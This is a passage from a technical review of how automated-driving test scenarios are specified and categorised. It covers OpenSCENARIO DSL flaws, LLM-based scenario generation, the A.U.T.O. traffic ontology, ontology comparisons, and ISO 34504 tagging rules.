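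In the experiments, FrenetiX drove all the vehicles and was given their waypoints. An automated vehicle under test would not follow those waypoints, and if it braked early, the other car might no longer end up where the declaration requires. The monitor would detect this, but it can only reject the run. If it did so whenever the vehicle drove cautiously, the remaining tests would misrepresent how the vehicle drives.

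### An overtaking manoeuvre that was not one

One of the generated runs satisfied the declaration for overtaking, although no one would call it overtaking. The declaration required the first car to start behind the second in the same lane, then to be in a lane to the second car's left, then to be ahead of it, and finally to be ahead of it in the same lane. In the run, both cars started in the middle lane. The first car moved into the left-hand lane and drew ahead, and the second then moved in behind it.

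Bartocci and colleagues present this as a useful discovery because it reveals a possibility that whoever wrote the declaration had not considered. They fix it by requiring the second car to be in the same lane at the start and at the end. As written, this requirement still allows the car to leave the lane and return in between. The full language can prevent this with a modifier that applies throughout.

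Of the seven test declarations, the hardest for RoadLogic to turn into runs was an overtaking manoeuvre in which the car in front had to keep its lane. This version was also the closest to what people mean by overtaking. In the first experiment, it was the only declaration for which planning took longer than simulation, and in the second it timed out especially often.

The cut-in above has the same kind of flaw. The other car has to start to the right of the ego vehicle and end in the same lane, but the scenario doesn't specify which of them changes lane. If the ego vehicle moves right and ends up behind the other car, all the conditions are met without a cut-in. The scenario's author could exclude this by using the DSL's `change_lane` action to require the other car to change lane to the left. That is better than requiring the ego vehicle to stay in its lane, since the test is meant to evaluate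 the ego vehicle's response.

### English above the code

Some people who need to understand a cut-in can't find such a flaw in code. The University of Warwick's two-level language gives regulators a separate, readable text, whereas OpenSCENARIO DSL is meant to serve people and machines with the same text. The British Standards Institution's *Formalised natural language description of scenarios for automated driving systems specification* is also aimed at regulators, approval authorities and safety engineers who do not write code. A two-level language lets a regulator check a scenario without learning to program, but someone has to make sure that the levels agree. OpenSCENARIO DSL avoids that extra check, but the regulator has to know what `at: end` leaves unspecified.

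Many researchers now use large language models to translate ordinary English into scenario code. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) that this substantially reduces the manual work of setting up a test. They also warn that the generated scenarios may read well but break physical constraints, for instance by including paths no vehicle could follow. The earlier reviews they compared all named validation as a major challenge, because there are no standard measures of a scenario's quality. Gamage and Gamage add that the models' code is useful only if a working compiler exists to run it, which most of this research assumes.

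Invalid code is the easiest problem to handle because a parser can detect it. *PCASim* (2026) splits each description into the road layout, the vehicles' starting positions and their behaviour, and retrieves material to help the model write the code. It then checks the syntax and takes a vote among several outputs. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) first expresses the scenario in a small intermediate language with a fixed grammar, then uses templates to convert it into a program in Scenic, an established scenario language. Because the templates supply the final code, the model has fewer chances to make syntax errors in it.

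Models can also add details that are not in the text. The translation prompt in *TrafficAlign* (2026) repeatedly instructs the model, GPT-5, not to infer anything and to enter "unspecified" where the description is unclear. It also instructs the model to turn "around 10" into exactly 10. This suits a format that accepts only whole numbers but discards the vagueness that a range in OpenSCENARIO DSL could preserve.

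A constraint solver can ensure that a scenario's speeds, distances and times agree, as RoadLogic's does, but it takes the constraints as given. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) also uses a solver to calculate the vehicles' motion, and criticises earlier systems as limited by the language or format they write scenarios in.

Checking whether the constraints express what the user meant is much harder. A vote among several outputs helps with random errors, but the model may misinterpret an ambiguous request the same way each time. People have this problem too, and ASAM notes that formalizing a verbal description often depends on experience or subjective interpretation. If asked for "a slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle", a model could return the flawed listing above. A parser would accept it, a solver would find runs for it, and a monitor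 would pass a run in which the ego vehicle changes lane instead of the slower car. Someone would have to watch that run or read the constraints closely to notice the mistake.

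## Ontologies that let software reason about traffic: the A.U.T.O. case

In the TNO–Delft framework, a person or a detection program has to assign each recorded case of braking to the "Braking" category. If the category contained a logical definition of braking, a general-purpose program could do this. Such definitions are usually written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which the World Wide Web Consortium developed for sharing data on the web. The Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.) is written in OWL and designed for recognising risky circumstances in city traffic. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues presented it in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022).

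### Axioms and facts

OWL separates *axioms*, which are general statements about classes, from *facts* about individuals. For example, an axiom can define a driver as a human who drives a vehicle. In description logic, the family of logics behind OWL, this is

Driver ≡ Human ⊓ ∃drives.Vehicle,

where ≡ means "is the same class as", ⊓ means "and", and ∃drives.Vehicle is the class of everything that drives at least one vehicle. The facts might be that Anna is a human, that Anna drives car 7, and that car 7 is a vehicle. A program called a *reasoner* infers that Anna is a driver, although nobody entered that. If another axiom states that no driver is a pedestrian, the reasoner also infers that Anna is not a pedestrian, and reports a contradiction if somebody enters her as one.

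The weaker axiom Driver ⊑ Human means only that every driver is human. The reasoner can use it to conclude that anything non-human is not a driver, but it needs a sufficient condition to recognise which individuals are drivers, as it does for the members of any class.

A reasoner can also compare classes without any facts. If the axioms define a cut-in by a lorry as a cut-in where the other vehicle is a lorry, the reasoner can prove that every cut-in by a lorry is a cut-in, which recordings alone cannot establish.

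OWL makes the *open-world assumption*, which means that the recorded facts may be incomplete. If no fact mentions a pedestrian, an ordinary database query returns that there is none, but an OWL reasoner draws no conclusion either way. This suits traffic because, as Westhofen and colleagues point out, perception software might fail to detect somebody in a carnival costume.

The assumption can also be inconvenient. A.U.T.O. defines a pedestrian as a human who drives no vehicle. If the facts state only that Ben is a human, the reasoner cannot classify him as a pedestrian, because he might be driving a car that nobody recorded. Someone has to add the fact that he is a pedestrian or that he drives no vehicle.

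### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a van is parked at the side of a street. Ben, entered as a pedestrian, stands just beyond it, where the driver of an approaching car cannot see him. The table shows how a reasoner would classify the situation using slightly simplified axioms from A.U.T.O.

| Facts | Axiom | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The van is a vehicle, has a speed of 0 and stands on a parking lane | A stationary vehicle on a parking lane is a parking vehicle | The van is a parking vehicle |
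| O is an occlusion, and O hides Ben | An occlusion that hides a pedestrian is an "occluded pedestrian" | O is an "occluded pedestrian" |
| The scenario contains O | A scenario that contains an "occluded pedestrian" belongs to the class of such scenarios | The scenario belongs to that class |

The occlusion is a separate individual because it involves Ben, the van and the observer, and a relation in OWL connects only two things. In the last row, the reasoner assigns a scenario instance to a scenario category. In the TNO–Delft framework, somebody has to write a method for this.

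However, a Python program has to calculate whether the van hides Ben before the reasoner runs, because description logic can't do the trigonometry required. The program draws lines from the observer's sensor past the outermost corners of the van and checks whether Ben is in the area behind it.

In an invented example, the sensor moves along a line 2 metres from the side of the van. Ben stands 3 metres from that line and 1 metre beyond the end of the van. When the sensor is *d* metres short of him, measured along the road, its line of sight to him passes the end of the van 3(*d* − 1)/*d* metres from the sensor's line. The van stops blocking the view when this distance falls to 2 metres, at *d* = 3. At 30 km/h, the car covers those 3 metres in 0.36 seconds.

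A.U.T.O. therefore still needs a detection algorithm, but at a lower level. Somebody has to program what counts as hidden or near, and the reasoner then derives the more complex classes from those basic relations.

### Six layers and sixteen risk factors

A.U.T.O. follows the *six-layer model*, a scheme for describing traffic and its surroundings. Several of the researchers behind A.U.T.O. had helped adapt the model for cities in 2021.

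| Layer | Contents | In the street with the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance objects | Lanes, parking lane, signs |
| 2 | Roadside structures | A school |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | The car, Ben, the van |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, darkness |
| 6 | Digital information | A message from a traffic light |

The van is in layer 4 because it could move, even if it stays parked throughout.

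The ontology consists of 26 OWL files. Each layer has a core with general classes, such as "lane", and separate files with more specific ones. Time, geometry, physics, activities, communication and perception have their own files because they are relevant to several layers.

To decide which classes to include, Westhofen and colleagues started from risk factors, which they call *criticality phenomena*. These are circumstances associated with a higher risk of an accident. They took a factor described in words, wrote a formal definition of it, and added any classes the definition needed. Every such class therefore has a documented connection to safety, which they found missing from earlier ontologies. An engineer can explain, for instance, why the ontology distinguishes an e-scooter from a bicycle. Their catalogue has about 300 factors, and they formalised 16, including these:

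| Risk factor | Condition |
|---|---|
| Heavy rain | At least 10 mm per hour |
| Strong braking | More than 4.61 m/s² for motor vehicles, 3.3 m/s² for bicycles |
| Vulnerable road user with road access | A pedestrian or cyclist less than 4 m from a driveable lane |
| High relative speed | A difference of at least 25% of the speed limit or the vehicle's top speed, whichever is lower |
| Intersecting paths | The times the two need to reach the crossing point add up to less than 8 s and differ by less than 3 s |
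| Small distance | The areas the two could reach within 1 s overlap |

This kind of logic requires sharp limits, but they produce odd results. The rules for rain cover 10 to just under 50 millimetres per hour and anything above 50, so rain of exactly 50 does not count as heavy. A parked van must have a speed of exactly 0, so a measured speed of 0.01 metres per second disqualifies it unless someone rounds the value first.

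The factors also indicate only possible danger. In the faulty zebra-crossing test, the car is 2.5 seconds from the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian needs 4.5 seconds to reach the middle of the car's lane. These times add up to 7 seconds and differ by 2 seconds, so A.U.T.O. would report intersecting paths, even though the car would pass without braking.

Some factors are too vague to define exactly, so Westhofen and colleagues approximate them with definitions that are either too narrow or too broad. "Misconduct" covers only driving at night without lights and one offence by cyclists, so it misses most misconduct. "Road access" is too broad, because it includes somebody standing behind a fence 3 metres from the road. In the main text, that definition is a one-way axiom of the kind that a reasoner can never use to identify a member. The appendix uses an equivalence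 instead, so the reasoner can recognise people near the road.

The reasoner cannot compare distances in the abstract because the Python code calculates them. For example, it could not prove that everyone within 2 metres of a lane is also within 4 metres of it. It can therefore prove that one category includes another only when the two differ in their logical structure. Westhofen and colleagues designed A.U.T.O. to answer such questions about classes but did not evaluate how well it does so.

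### What the reasoner found in Aachen

Westhofen and colleagues tested their tools on inD, a set of drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four junctions in Aachen, Germany. In one recording, a car has to brake when a pedestrian appears from behind parked vehicles. The tools detected that the parked vehicles hid the car and the pedestrian from each other, that their relative speed was high, that the pedestrian had access to the road, and finally that the distance between them was small. They did not classify the braking as strong because the car's deceleration was just under the threshold of 4.61 metres per second squared. Westhofen and colleagues consider this an inherent limitation of yes-or-no thresholds.

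They then analysed four scenarios from each junction, with a total of 361 road users and three minutes of traffic. At one scene per second, the tools found 114,922 risk factors in 183 scenes, or 628 per scene. Westhofen and colleagues convert this to 1.74 per road user per scene, but they divide by all 361 road users, when each scenario contains only about 23 on average. Their breakdown by junction gives totals of 17 to 50 per road user per scene.

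Between 76% and 95% of these occlusions involve hidden traffic infrastructure, such as lane markings behind cars. The definition of an occlusion makes this likely, because an object counts as occluded even if only a small part of it is hidden, and anything with a height above zero counts as blocking the view completely.

Finding hundreds of risk factors in every scene weakens the argument that the list of factors will eventually be complete. Westhofen and colleagues propose to look for dangerous encounters that no known factor explains, add the missing factors, and repeat this until unexplained encounters become rare. But with so many factors in every scene, almost any encounter will appear to have an explanation, even if the list is incomplete. Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that the high count raises doubts about how specific the definitions are.

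They also tested whether occlusions are associated with intersecting paths. Among 1,386 pairs of a car and a pedestrian, eight had intersecting paths, and seven of those also had an occlusion. This is weak evidence of an association because 62% of all pairs had an occlusion. If the two factors were unrelated, at least seven of the eight would still have one about 12% of the time. The correlation was 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

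Westhofen and colleagues had also expected paths to intersect more often after an occlusion than before it. However, they report figures for small distances rather than intersecting paths. Small distances began on average 0.87 seconds after occlusions, but the standard deviation was 5.83 seconds, so they must often have begun before the occlusions.

The evaluation shows that the method runs on real traffic, but its rates of false alarms and missed factors are unknown because nobody compared the results with human labels. The tools also treat the recorded positions as exact, which is reasonable for drone recordings. However, a car's own sensors might give only a 70% probability that an object is a pedestrian, and A.U.T.O. cannot include that uncertainty in its inferences.

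### Time and computing cost

OWL has no built-in way to represent time. A.U.T.O. represents a scenario as a series of scenes. A cyclist appears in each scene as a new individual, linked to the previous one by the relation "identical to".

This is enough to express some offences. Under German law, cyclists have priority on a zebra crossing only if they dismount. An if–then rule in A.U.T.O. checks for a cyclist who is on the pavement in one scene and on the crossing in the next, while a driver approaches on an intersecting path. Variables in the rule allow it to track the same cyclist across both scenes.

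Repeating every individual for each scene greatly increases the computation needed. With 280 objects, a junction recorded three times a second for 30 seconds produces 25,200 individuals and about 635 million possible pairs. Westhofen and colleagues give ten times as many individuals, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Their tools therefore reason about each scene separately, then merge the scenes and keep only the individuals that matter for factors involving time. For the 16 scenarios, they left out the second stage because of the amount of data, so those results do not cover the cyclist rule. They give no computing times, but report that the Pellet reasoner needed a great deal of time and memory.

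In *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2024) combined the ontology with temporal logic, which earlier methods had used to monitor traffic without an ontology. Suppose we know that Anna is driving a car at one moment and know nothing about the next. A search for people who at some moment are not pedestrians finds her, because no one is a driver and a pedestrian at once, but a search for people who are never pedestrians does not, because she may have got out of the car by the next moment.

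The searches were timed on simulated traffic at two junctions, with 20 seconds of traffic at ten scenes per second. The fastest search, for paths that intersect those of pedestrians or cyclists, took 25.5 seconds. Others took minutes or hours, and a search for vehicles that changed lanes without signalling reached the ten-hour limit at a junction with 79 individuals. A quick preliminary check had excluded 99.83% of the candidate combinations, but each of the remaining 960 had to be checked in all 200 scenes.

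In 2025, Westhofen, Jung and Neider presented a faster method in *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting*. It splits each search into a condition on the present scene and a condition on the scenes that follow. For example, "eventually a pedestrian" becomes "a pedestrian now, or eventually a pedestrian from the next scene on". This split let them use fast standard methods more often, and their method was faster than the 2024 program in every benchmark, in some cases by a factor of about 100.

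Even at that rate, a search that used to take an hour would take 36 seconds, longer than the traffic being searched lasts. That is fast enough for sorting recordings after a test drive but too slow for a vehicle that has to monitor its surroundings as it drives.

### From individuals to a running scenario

A.U.T.O. starts with traffic and infers which classes it belongs to. Westhofen and colleagues deliberately excluded the opposite task, generating a scenario that belongs to a given class, because it requires a different design. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) uses an ontology to produce traffic but relies on a person to supply the details.

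They study *corner cases*, situations that seldom appear in the data used to train perception software. They built a master ontology of 100 classes, most of them taken from OpenSCENARIO's documentation. The rest describe types of corner case, from a faulty camera pixel to a traffic participant who behaves unexpectedly.

A scenario designer writes a short Python script, and a generator turns it into individuals linked by relations. In one example, a car drives into thick fog. The individuals include the car, a trigger that responds to the distance travelled, and an action that changes the weather. Of the scenario's 94 individuals, 67 come with the master ontology and 27 are new. A converter then writes an OpenSCENARIO file, which the CARLA simulator runs without further changes.

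Bogdoll and colleagues demonstrated ten scenarios, including a vending machine that falls onto the road, a crowd of runners and a close cut-in. They made two of them by automatically merging existing scenarios, which is easier when scenarios share a common structure than when each has its own script. The faulty pixel scenario was the least convincing because it has no individuals of its own and someone has to manually start the script that simulates it.

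The process makes little use of the ontology for reasoning. The ontology's individuals hold much the same information as the OpenSCENARIO file, and the designer chooses the type of corner case by calling a function. Each run produces a single scenario instance. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that, in future, rules could be used to infer the type and software could generate variations of each scenario.

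A reasoner could check that decision after the simulation. Westhofen and colleagues suggest using A.U.T.O. to test whether a simulated run belongs to the class the tester intended. This would catch a "hidden pedestrian" scenario in which the pedestrian is visible, provided the data contain enough information to rule out an occlusion.

### How the ontologies compare

Researchers have built many ontologies for automated driving, often for a single purpose. In *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*, Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner (2023) compared 19 approaches by how abstractly they describe objects and movement. One approach describes roads with terms such as "slippery" and "icy" because its test generator can handle only a few values per parameter. Another includes the exact geometry of the road because its users want to test how a vehicle plans its path. Zipfl and colleagues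 conclude that the right amount of detail depends on which part of the vehicle is being tested.

They also checked each approach for eleven kinds of content. Only four of the 19 cover the condition of the road, and seven cover environmental conditions such as weather. A.U.T.O. covers every kind except road condition, so by this count it can represent freezing air but not an icy road. The check doesn't measure what a reasoner can infer from an ontology.

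*Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* attempts to compare A.U.T.O., ASAM's OpenXOntology and the paper's own ontology numerically. Two of its measures divide the number of statements (relationships and restrictions) by either the number of classes or the number of properties, which are types of relation or attribute such as "drives" or "has speed". A third measures how often the same class appears in more than one place in the hierarchy, and a fourth measures how evenly the branches are filled. The paper also counts how many classes resemble one of 495 terms from ISO 34504, a standard for categorising scenarios.

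| | A.U.T.O. | OpenXOntology | The paper's ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 284 | 346 | 240 |
| Properties | 188 | 98 | 38 |
| Restrictions | 43 | 24 | 256 |
| Statements per class | 9.59 | 8.83 | 10.58 |
| Statements per property | 14.49 | 31.16 | 66.82 |
| Redundancy | 52.3% | 84.8% | 0% |
| Branch balance | 0.86 | 1.46 | 1.76 |
| Classes that match ISO 34504 | 10 | 51 | 39 |

The paper's own ontology ranks first on all four structural measures, but these partly favour simpler ontologies. If A.U.T.O. merged its 188 properties into 38 and kept the same number of statements, it would score 71.7 statements per property and rank first, although it could express less. The redundancy measure penalises classes with several parents, which are a natural way to represent overlapping categories. The number of classes is also uncertain, since Westhofen and colleagues counted 676 in A.U.T.O.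 in 2024.

The comparison with ISO 34504 is more informative because it uses an outside reference, but it relies on a language model's measure of how similar two terms are, and two ontologies can use the same word for different things. Even OpenXOntology, which has the most matches, has only about one match for every ten terms in the standard.

A.U.T.O. states that a cloud is part of the sky and that the classes "cloud" and "sky" have no members in common. The paper also reports this as a contradiction, but the two statements are compatible, just as a wheel is part of a car without being a car.

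One strength of the paper's ontology is its restrictions, which are meant to exclude implausible scenarios, such as a zebra crossing on a motorway. The ontology also divides the road around the ego vehicle into numbered cells, which can be used instead of precise positions. A cut-in becomes a sequence of four cells that software can look for in recordings. But at 70 km/h a cell is about 20 metres long, so cut-ins 5 and 15 metres ahead can produce the same sequence.

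None of these measures tests whether an ontology classifies traffic correctly. A better comparison would run each ontology on the same human-labelled recordings and count the errors.

A shared ontology would make such a test easier, and OpenXOntology is the most obvious candidate. ASAM has released it as an OWL file, with documentation and examples of how to extend it. The user guide dates from January 2022, but ASAM still lists the ontology's status as "Concept" and invites members to suggest improvements. In 2022, Bogdoll and colleagues wrote that it served as a taxonomy for the time being. The 24 restrictions counted in 2025 fit that description, since a reasoner can infer little from them beyond the hierarchy of terms.

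## Tag trees and ISO 34504: how categories are named and searched

Engineers can search a scenario database without a reasoner if every scenario carries tags such as "turning" or "heavy rain", because the program then only has to compare words. Everyone has to tag scenarios with the same words, though, since a search for "changing lane" will miss a cut-in that somebody tagged as "merging".

*Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposed a fixed vocabulary of tags for traffic in Singapore, arranged in trees from general to specific. An accompanying catalogue describes 67 scenario categories with these tags. The catalogue later became one of the inputs to the international standard ISO 34504, *Road vehicles* (2024).

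| Tree | Main tags |
|---|---|
| Road user | Vehicle, vulnerable road user |
| Lateral activity | Going straight, changing lane, turning, swerving |
| Longitudinal activity | Driving forward, reversing, standing still |
| Initial state | Direction, position relative to the ego vehicle, moving or standing still |
| Road layout | Straight, curved, junction, pedestrian crossing |
| Weather and light | Type of weather, time of day, street lighting, glare |

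Some of these tags need a definition. "Going straight", for example, describes movement relative to the lane, so it includes a car that follows its lane round a bend. Other tags require judgement. Every object in front of a camera blocks part of the view, but de Gelder and Op den Camp reserve "view blocking" for objects that hide a significant part of an area where a road user is likely to be. This definition excludes trivial occlusions, such as the thousands that A.U.T.O. detected in Aachen, but people may disagree about what is significant.

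### A list, groups and a sequence

The simplest way to define a category is to list its tags. For "driving on a straight road", the list could be "going straight", "driving forward" and "straight". De Gelder and Op den Camp put the name of the tree in front of each tag because "left", for example, can describe a turn or a lane change.

A plain list of tags is ambiguous when a category involves a second vehicle, because it doesn't show which vehicle each tag describes. In the category "oncoming vehicle turns right at signalised junction", the ego vehicle goes straight on and the other vehicle turns across its path. The tags "going straight" and "turning right" would fit equally well if the ego vehicle turned and the other went straight, which is a different test because the ego vehicle would then normally have to give way. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore group the tags separately for the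 ego vehicle, the other vehicle and the junction.

They mistakenly write that their example assumes right-hand traffic. An oncoming car that turns right crosses the ego vehicle's path only where traffic keeps left, as in Singapore. In Germany, the same tags would describe two cars whose paths do not cross. A database that covers both countries therefore needs another tag for the side of the road, which ISO 34504 provides.

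Groups are still not enough for a cut-in, because the other car's role changes partway through. De Gelder and Op den Camp define "cut in at merging lanes" with a sequence:

| Group | Aspect | First | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | Lateral activity | Going straight | Going straight |
| | Longitudinal activity | Driving forward | Driving forward |
| Other road user | Type | Vehicle | Vehicle |
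| | Lead vehicle | No leader | Leader |
| | Lateral activity | Changing lane | Changing lane |
| | Longitudinal activity | Driving forward | Driving forward |
| Static environment | Road layout | Straight, merge | Straight, merge |

Only one row changes. If the tags were unordered, they would also fit a car that starts in front of the ego vehicle and moves out of its lane, which opens a gap instead of closing one. The definition does not specify the direction of the lane change, so it covers cut-ins from either side.

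The sequence partly makes up for the lack of events in the TNO–Delft scenario category, which cannot specify the order of its acts. If the columns apply to all road users at once, an engineer could also use them to distinguish a cut-in from a scenario where the ego vehicle brakes first to let another vehicle in. "Decelerating" would go in the ego vehicle's second column for the cut-in and in its first column when it brakes to let the other vehicle in.

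Grouped tags take slightly more work to search, because the program has to match each group in the category to a road user in the recording. If the category has two other road users and the recording has ten, there are 90 ways to match them. A computer can check these almost instantly, whereas some of the temporal searches with A.U.T.O. took hours.

### Broad, narrow and overlapping categories

An engineer can make a category broader or narrower by choosing a tag higher or lower in the tree. "A vehicle changes lane" matches many varied recordings, which helps when a system has to deal with all kinds of traffic. "A bus changes lane to the left" matches fewer recordings, but they are more similar, so they are easier to describe with the same parameters and more useful for investigating a specific weakness.

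The number of categories grows quickly as they get narrower. ISO 34504 has 24 tags for kinds of vehicle and nine for kinds of drivable area, so dividing the single category "cut-in" by both would produce 216 categories, and adding weather or light would produce more. Some, such as a tram cutting in on a motorway, would stay empty. In TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the organisation's Henk Goossens describes a trade-off between keeping the number of categories manageable and covering the whole ODD in enough detail to reflect whatever affects the system's performance.

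The categories may also overlap, as in the TNO–Delft framework. In the older typologies that de Gelder and Op den Camp cite, such as one from the US Department of Transportation, each case belongs to only one category. This suits crash statistics because each crash counts once and the percentages add up to 100, so an official can see which type deserves attention first.

Mutually exclusive groups need a rule for cases that fit more than one. Suppose a lorry brakes at a junction in the rain and the ego vehicle nearly hits it. If the groups are "junction", "vehicle ahead brakes" and "rain", somebody has to decide which takes precedence. If the case is filed under "junction", an engineer who later studies braking in the rain will not find it. With overlapping categories, the case appears in searches for all three.

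Tags can also define mutually exclusive categories, but only if an engineer chooses them carefully. Requiring a tag doesn't exclude scenarios that also have other tags, so the category "daytime" includes daytime scenarios with heavy rain. To exclude those, the engineer must also require a contrary tag such as "dry". Even neighbouring tags in a tree may both apply. In ISO's example, a broken-down passenger car has one tag for being a passenger car and another for being broken down.

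### Why the light tags have no lux values

De Gelder and Op den Camp want tags to be as specific and quantifiable as possible, and for weather they follow meteorological definitions. For light, they decided against the obvious measure, lux (the unit of illuminance), after a study of how well emergency braking systems detect pedestrians. At night, the light level at a typical junction with street lights easily varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000 depending on the position under a lamp. Other nearby light sources also made a large difference, so an average would not have described the junction.

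They therefore tag the conditions instead, such as the time of day and whether there is artificial light. Glare has its own branch because a low sun or an oncoming car's high beams can dazzle a camera however bright the surroundings are.

This makes tagging practical, but it puts very different tests in the same category. If light levels vary by a factor of 1,000, one pedestrian might cross in 30 lux under a lamp and another in 0.03 lux further along the pavement, and both would be tagged "at night with street lights". A vehicle could pass every test in that category because all the pedestrians were under lamps. The tag is good enough for finding recordings, but the scenario instance also needs to include the light level at the pedestrian's position.

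### What ISO 34504 standardises

Accident databases in Europe and the United States already had their own categories, but generally did not share them. ISO 34504 provides a common set of tags and rules for building categories from them, but does not prescribe a list of categories. Its tags cover road users and other moving objects, scenery, environmental conditions, additional information about the scenario and the intended use in tests.

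The central rule is easy to program. If *T*(*C*) is the set of tags that define category *C*, and *T*(*s*) is the set of tags that apply to scenario *s*, then *s* belongs to *C* if

*T*(*C*) ⊆ *T*(*s*).

Category *C*₂ therefore includes category *C*₁ if *T*(*C*₂) ⊆ *T*(*C*₁), so a program can establish inclusion by comparing the two lists of tags. The program must take the groups into account and use the trees, so that a scenario tagged "bus" also counts as one with a "vehicle".

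The rule is easy to get backwards because a category with more tags contains fewer scenarios. For example, "daytime" includes "daytime and heavy rain". The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), had this example reversed, and ISO corrected it in the published standard.

Under ISO 34504, however, a scenario with heavy rain in its data belongs to the category "heavy rain" even if nobody tagged it. The test de Gelder and colleagues suggested for their framework is stricter and excludes any instance that lacks the category's tag. The ISO approach takes more work, because a search that looks only at tags can miss scenarios that belong in the results.

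The standard leaves the meaning of many tags open. One organisation may call a car "faster" if it is any faster than the vehicle under test, while another may require it to be faster by 1 metre per second for at least a second. ISO illustrates the same problem with a bus and six cars in the next lane. One car is clearly in front of the bus and one clearly is not, but for the other four the answer depends on whether "in front" refers to the front, centre or rear of each vehicle.

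De Gelder, who chaired the work, told TNO that the group deliberately left out such details because their significance depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a standard that has to cover both car parks and motorways. In the same article, however, he says the standard helps regulators eliminate "all ambiguity" from safety assessment. That claim is too strong, since the standard's own drawing of a bus shows that some ambiguity remains. Databases that follow the standard therefore still need to publish their thresholds.

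At least one tag covers cases a tester would want to keep apart. "Yielding" applies both to a road user who gives way to the vehicle under test and to one who should give way. A driver who stops at a junction and a driver who ignores the sign and pulls out can therefore both have this tag.

The standard also differs from the Singapore trees in how it classifies motorcycles. De Gelder and Op den Camp classed them as vehicles because they ride in a different part of the road from bicycles and at different speeds. ISO 34504 puts them under "cyclist", together with e-bikes and skateboards. A search for vehicles that change lane would therefore find a motorcycle cutting in with the Singapore tags but miss it with the ISO 34504 tags.

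### Matching tags to the operational design domain

A companion standard, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), specifies how to describe an ODD. It divides an ODD's conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. ISO 34504 takes most of its scenery tags from ISO 34503. For example, it repeats all eight types of drivable area, from motorways to shared spaces, and adds driveways.

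The shared words are meant to make searching easier. ISO 34503 suggests combining ODD attributes with behaviour labels to search a central library, which is expected to hold scenarios for many different ODDs. A manufacturer of a motorway system could search for "motorway" and "changing lane" and exclude everything recorded in cities.

The two standards require different levels of precision. An ODD specification must include an objective measurement for each attribute. If a system can handle only light rain, the ODD should specify a limit such as 2.5 millimetres per hour, and it should give a radius for curves. ISO 34504 tags a curve only as "curved", "left" or "right". A manufacturer whose system needs curves with a radius of at least 600 metres can use the tag to find curves, but then has to check each curve's radius in the data.

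Broad terms also work differently in the two standards. An ODD that includes an attribute such as rainfall without further detail includes every kind of rainfall listed under it, so the system has to cope with all of them. A scenario category with a broad tag allows any of the more specific ones but doesn't require them all. A tester could fill the category "rain" with only drizzle and still comply with ISO 34504, but the results would not support an ODD that includes downpours. Anyone who uses the category as evidence therefore has to show which kinds of rain its scenarios contain.

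### Who shaped the standard and who uses it

TNO led the development of ISO 34504, and de Gelder chaired it from the start in 2018. Vehicle manufacturers, test organisations, researchers and regulators from the European Union, the United States, Japan and elsewhere took part. The published standard concentrates on categories. ASAM's *ISO/AWI 34504* describes an early version that would also have covered the attributes needed to construct a complete test scenario, such as links to road networks and 3D models.

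TNO describes its own StreetWise method as the foundation of the standard, so it has an interest in the standard's success. In 2024, de Gelder thought the standard would very likely be widely adopted. He also said that it gives examples rather than instructions for using the tags, and hoped for a harmonised way of applying them.

The clearest sign that ISO 34504 has been used since then is in ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), which explains how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. It makes ISO 34504 a normative reference, which means that some or all of ISO 34504's content counts as requirements of ISO 34505. But selecting tags is only one of the nine ways ISO 34505 lists to identify scenarios, so a manufacturer can start with another method, such as analysing crash data.

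Researchers have also built on the tags. The comparison of ontologies used ISO 34504 as its benchmark, counting matches with the standard. RWTH Aachen University's *SUNRISE Ontology*, from a European research project, expresses ODD and scenario concepts in OWL and aligns them with ISO 34503 and ISO 34504. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the SUNRISE project also designed a framework that connects separate scenario databases and lets users query them for scenarios. Common tags are most valuable in a system like this because one query has to work on databases that different organisations built.

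These examples show that the standard is used, but much of that use is closely connected to the people who wrote it. De Gelder is a co-author of the 2025 project report behind the SUNRISE ontology, and none of the examples is a manufacturer's safety case. ISO 34504 also has a competitor in ASAM's OpenLABEL standard, which includes a British taxonomy for ODDs. The scenario database Safety Pool used OpenLABEL tags in 2021. ISO lists OpenLABEL among its inputs, so the vocabularies are related, but a database that already uses one would still have to translate its tags into the other.

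Software can now do much of the tagging, whichever vocabulary a database uses. *Why Braking?* (2025) describes a program that works on data recorded on board a vehicle. The program applies fixed rules to tag what each road user does and how it interacts with the ego vehicle, and filters out irrelevant objects. It then turns the remaining data into sentences for a large language model, which rewrites them, picks a category from a list in the prompt and explains its choice.

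The database stores both the tags and the model's output, so an engineer can search by attribute or look for descriptions similar to a given one. Similarity search can find cases that nobody thought to create a tag for, which is useful after a vehicle has braked for no obvious reason. It is less suitable for counting the cut-ins in a database, because it only ranks scenarios by resemblance, and someone still has to decide how similar a scenario must be to count as a cut-in.

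## Measuring coverage by category: ten motorway categories in the highD data

Once engineers have defined a cut-in, they can count the cut-ins in a database and decide whether there are enough. They cannot do this with scenario instances alone, because gaps and speeds vary continuously. There are infinitely many possible cut-ins between one with a gap of 20 metres and one with a gap of 21, so any finite number of tests covers almost none of the possibilities.

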